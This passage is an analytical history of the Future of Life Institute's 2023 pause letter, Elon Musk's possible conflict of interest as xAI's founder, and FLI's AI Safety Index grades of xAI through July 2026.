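Other critics doubted that a pause could work. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called it "a terrible idea" because advanced AI was already helping people in education and health care. He thought only governments could enforce a pause, and he did not want them halting technologies they did not understand. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could warn about AI, shared FLI's fear but thought the research would go ahead in China. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. The claim that six months was too short to catch up also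 matters for the suspicions about Musk.

### The charge that Musk wanted time to catch up

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company that a pause would have affected most, and was its biggest early donor. In 2018 he told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and proposed to run it himself, according to Capelouto. The other founders refused, and Musk left. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he criticised the company on Twitter. He also objected to its for-profit arm and to the billions it had accepted from Microsoft.

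Musk was also preparing to compete with it. He incorporated X.AI Corp., later known as xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter. The Wall Street Journal and other newspapers did not report this until mid-April, so most people who read the letter in March did not know that one of its best-known signatories had just founded an AI company. A few days before those reports, Business Insider had reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, for an AI project at Twitter.

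The terms of the pause would have suited a newcomer. The pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to stop work on its next model, while a company with no model could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level. Musk's company was only weeks old and had little chance of passing that level within six months. He gave up nothing by signing, and he would have gained some time if the labs had complied.

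Tegmark dismissed the suggestion that Musk was trying to slow his competitors. He told Reuters on 31 March that it was "quite hilarious" and that the letter was "not about one company". He said this about two weeks before newspapers reported on X.AI. His answer also concerns FLI's motives more than Musk's. FLI could have wanted a pause for everyone's safety while Musk, as a signatory, also wanted it for his own benefit.

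In June 2023 Musk told a technology conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). If that was true when he signed, he cannot have been counting on the pause to give him a head start. But he said it almost three months after signing, when the labs had clearly not stopped and his own company was public knowledge. It was also a convenient explanation for having called for a pause while starting a competitor.

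The dates show that Musk had a conflict of interest when he signed, but not that this was his reason for signing. He had warned about AI before OpenAI existed, and at the same conference in June he again called for strong regulation and spoke of a possible "catastrophic outcome". He may have sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, expected that nobody would, and decided to build a competing system in the meantime. From the outside, that would look the same as a cynical attempt to delay OpenAI. Only his private messages from that month, or evidence that he turned down an opportunity that a pause would have closed to him, could distinguish the two.

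The charge is a much weaker explanation of the letter itself. The letter's main scientific supporters, Bengio and Russell, were university professors. Tegmark and his colleagues had been making similar arguments since the Puerto Rico conference, and Musk did not choose the letter's terms.

### What followed

No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the problem one of collective action and guessed that the people behind the letter had meant it as "a conversation starter". Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4, and he blamed their failure to halt on a "race to the bottom".

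FLI did get the conversation it wanted. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, used the letter to urge its member states to act faster on its principles for AI ethics. In April, FLI published its policy recommendations in a paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

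## Musk's AI company and the institute, 2023 to 2026

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing FLI's letter calling for a pause. He had incorporated the company before the letter came out. xAI's stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. In online discussions that week, Musk said he would halt the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic, so he wanted to build it in a way he considered safe. He proposed making an AI as curious as possible, because he thought it would find a universe with people more interesting than one without them and would therefore want humanity to survive.

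The idea has an obvious weakness, since a researcher can be very curious about mice without treating them well. But it shows where Musk and FLI disagreed. Both thought superintelligence could be catastrophic. FLI believed companies and governments could still agree to hold it back, while Musk assumed somebody would build it and wanted to take part.

Musk continued to warn about the danger of AI while running an AI company. In September 2023 he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In 2024 he put the chance of AI going "bad" at 10 to 20 percent. In late 2025 he predicted that in the long term AI would be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". In spring 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against Altman, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all".

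Musk gave another reason for building AI anyway in August 2026, when he spoke to the staff of Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. According to a report in The Information, cited by Landymore (2026) in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, he told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore thought this made no sense, because it should not matter who builds it first if nobody can control the result.

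One version of the argument is coherent. A developer who could not control a superintelligence might still have shaped its values beforehand, which was roughly the hope behind the plan for a curious AI in 2023. But in this second-hand account, Musk did not make that argument or claim that his company would be more careful than its rivals.

### How FLI grades AI companies

FLI began grading companies on safety in December 2024, and xAI has been in all four editions of the AI Safety Index. FLI's staff first collect evidence on each company from its technical documents, policies and research, from news reports and from standard safety tests. They also send each company a survey. They then sort the evidence into six domains:

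- risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities
- current harms
- safety frameworks, the written rules for what a company will do as its models become more dangerous
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

Each of the six domains has four to ten indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws. The July 2026 edition had 37 indicators and seven outside reviewers. Reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the domain scores.

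The reviewers do not work for the companies, but some have close ties to FLI. Russell, an early adviser to FLI and an expert it consulted on the pause letter, has sat on every panel. Tegmark invited the first panel's members. FLI also chooses the indicators, and two of them concern FLI: whether a company answered the survey, and whether its people endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that avoids FLI can therefore lose some credit for that alone. The effect on its overall score is probably small, because these are two of the ten indicators in a single domain.

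A larger problem is that FLI depends mostly on what companies publish. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that does not disclose its practices.

### xAI's grades

| Edition | xAI | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D- (0.75), fifth of six | Anthropic, C (2.13) | Meta, F (0.65) |
| July 2025 | D (1.23), fourth of seven | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) | DeepSeek, F (0.37) |
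| December 2025 | D (1.17), fourth of eight | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Alibaba Cloud, D- (0.98) |
| July 2026 | F (0.65), seventh of nine | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) |

xAI's first result was very uneven. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it scored zero for risk assessment because it had published no substantial tests of its models before release. But its 2.23 for transparency and communication was the highest score in that domain, ahead of Anthropic's 1.63. Reviewers liked its public warnings about extreme risks and its support for a California safety bill. Answering the survey also helped, since FLI lowered the grade in that domain for companies that did not engage with it.

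xAI's survey answers were unusually frank. Asked whether it had a safety team, it replied, "Not yet but interviews starting". Asked about an internal audit team, the person filling in the form wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening." This was presumably Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had defended the pause letter and was advising xAI. The company also answered that checking models for dangerous abilities during training did not yet apply to it, because its models were "not frontier".

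FLI considered adding a third of a grade point for smaller companies, which would have raised xAI's score, but dropped the idea to keep the scoring simple. This first edition shows no sign that FLI was lenient toward a company owned by its early donor.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) raised xAI to a D, but reviewers finished scoring before they could consider its new model, Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) listed xAI's publication of a finished safety framework as progress, but still gave the company an F for both current harms and existential safety. It also recommended that xAI allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

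When Reuters asked xAI about the December 2025 grades, it received the reply "Legacy media lies", which appeared to be an automatic message, according to the version of the story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). The reply therefore doesn't show whether anyone at xAI disputed the findings. The company had engaged with FLI more seriously through the survey, which it answered for each of the first three editions.

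It did not answer for the fourth. In July 2026 xAI's overall grade fell to an F, with lower grades in four domains:

- risk assessment, from D to D-
- safety frameworks, from D+ to D
- governance and accountability, from D to F
- information sharing, from C to D

The missing survey probably explains part of the fall, particularly in governance, where it asks many questions about whistleblowers that outsiders can hardly answer. But the reviewers also had complaints that a completed survey would not have fixed. One found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research themselves. That ability matters because an AI that can improve AI might advance faster than people can supervise it. xAI's framework set danger thresholds but did not specify who had to act when a model crossed one, or tie the thresholds to release decisions. The reviewers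 considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Reviewers based xAI's F for current harms on reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale and to make fake nude pictures of real people, including minors. The Future of Life Institute listed no progress for xAI. In its recommendations, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, almost two years after xAI said it was interviewing for one.

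xAI did have some things in its favour. After two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions in 2025, one of which led it to make racially charged statements, xAI began publishing the instructions. Anthropic was the only other company in the July 2026 edition to do this. But xAI had published no full description of how it wants its models to behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

The July 2026 edition also touches on the FLI pledge Musk signed in 2018 not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. According to FLI, xAI is now committed to supplying AI to the military "without ideological constraints". This commitment does not show that Musk broke the pledge, since armed forces use AI for many tasks besides choosing targets, but it leaves open whether xAI would turn down work that the pledge rules out.

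### A shared cause in California

Musk and FLI both supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, including outside evaluations and reports of safety incidents. Musk stated his support in a post on X. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

This is the best evidence from the xAI years that Musk's concern about safety could outweigh his business interests. The bill would also have burdened his rivals, but xAI, which did not yet have a safety team, would probably have found it harder to comply than companies that already tested their models extensively.

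xAI did little to follow up on his support. By 3 June 2026, when FLI stopped collecting evidence for its July edition, it had found no public position from the company on three later state bills: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the Illinois bill. FLI also found no position from xAI on whether federal law should override state rules on AI. In Europe, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code without that restriction. One reviewer described a gap between what Musk says and what his company says and does.

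### The statements of 2025 and 2026

FLI's October 2025 statement went much further than the pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio were among the scientists who backed the statement.

Musk almost certainly had not signed by June 2026. FLI counted six signatories at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, but none at xAI. It was also looking for company leaders, and credited the Chinese company Z.ai with the signature of its chief executive, Peng Zhang, so it is very unlikely to have missed Musk's.

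The difference between the two texts may explain why Musk signed only the first. The pause would have barely affected his new company, but a prohibition on superintelligence would have stopped xAI from pursuing the technology he had said in 2023 he wanted to build safely. He had also said that nobody could stop superintelligence, which gave him another reason not to sign, though he had signed the pause letter while expecting the labs to ignore it.

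FLI next endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. It lists more than 40 organisations as supporters, including trade unions, Christian groups, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Pause AI. Neither xAI nor SpaceX is among them. It is unclear whether Musk signed as an individual. His prediction that AI will eventually be in charge does not settle this, because he could expect that outcome and still oppose it.

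By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option of a pause, and Hassabis had said he would support one, although all three wanted rivals to stop at the same time. FLI's account of these announcements does not include Musk, who had signed its 2023 call for a pause.

### What Tegmark has said

Tegmark was still hopeful about Musk in November 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election with Musk's support. He told The Guardian that Musk might persuade Trump to adopt AI safety standards, and he saw Musk's support for SB 1047 as a sign that Musk still cared about the issue.

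Tegmark has since criticized the industry as a whole. In July 2025 he said the grades showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding safety standards like those for medicine and aircraft. That December he told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it. When FLI published the next grades, he said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

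These remarks apply to xAI as much as to its competitors. His complaint in the BNN Bloomberg story that companies lobby against binding standards fits xAI less well, because FLI's own evidence shows that the company has mostly stayed out of arguments about legislation and that Musk once took FLI's side.

### The donation rule and the missing advisers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not accept money from Musk's AI company. In June 2026 it already had a rule against donations from "Big Tech" and from companies trying to build AGI, but its finances page did not name any AI company. An August copy of FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states more simply that FLI accepts no donations from AI companies. By 13 November, FLI had added to its finances page that the rule covers Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI".

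FLI gave no reason for adding the names. It had rewritten much of the page, adding a refusal of government money and more detail about its spending, so it may have added the names only to clarify an existing rule. The names are not evidence that either company had offered a donation. FLI also changed its description of Musk's original gift. In June it wrote that he "funded" the first academic grant programme in AI safety, and in November that he "provided seed funding" for it. The new wording makes his role sound smaller, although he paid for most of the programme's first round.

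The rule covers companies but does not mention the personal money or private foundations of the people who own or run them. Read literally, it would allow FLI to accept a donation from Musk himself or from the Musk Foundation. FLI might refuse one under its separate conflict-of-interest policy, since a gift from the owner of a company it grades would raise the same suspicion as a gift from the company. The question has probably had little practical importance lately, because FLI reported only $85,000 in income from individual and new donors for 2024, which makes a large personal gift from Musk that year unlikely.

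It is harder to tell when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped listing Musk as an adviser. By 28 September 2026, it listed no outside advisers on its people page. Wikipedia's listing of Musk from May 2023 may have been out of date, so the change may have come earlier than that. FLI does not explain the change on the page, and there is no known announcement of it.

FLI stopped listing any of its outside advisers, including Russell, who was still grading AI companies for the institute in the summer of 2026. The missing list is therefore not evidence that Musk resigned or that FLI removed him.
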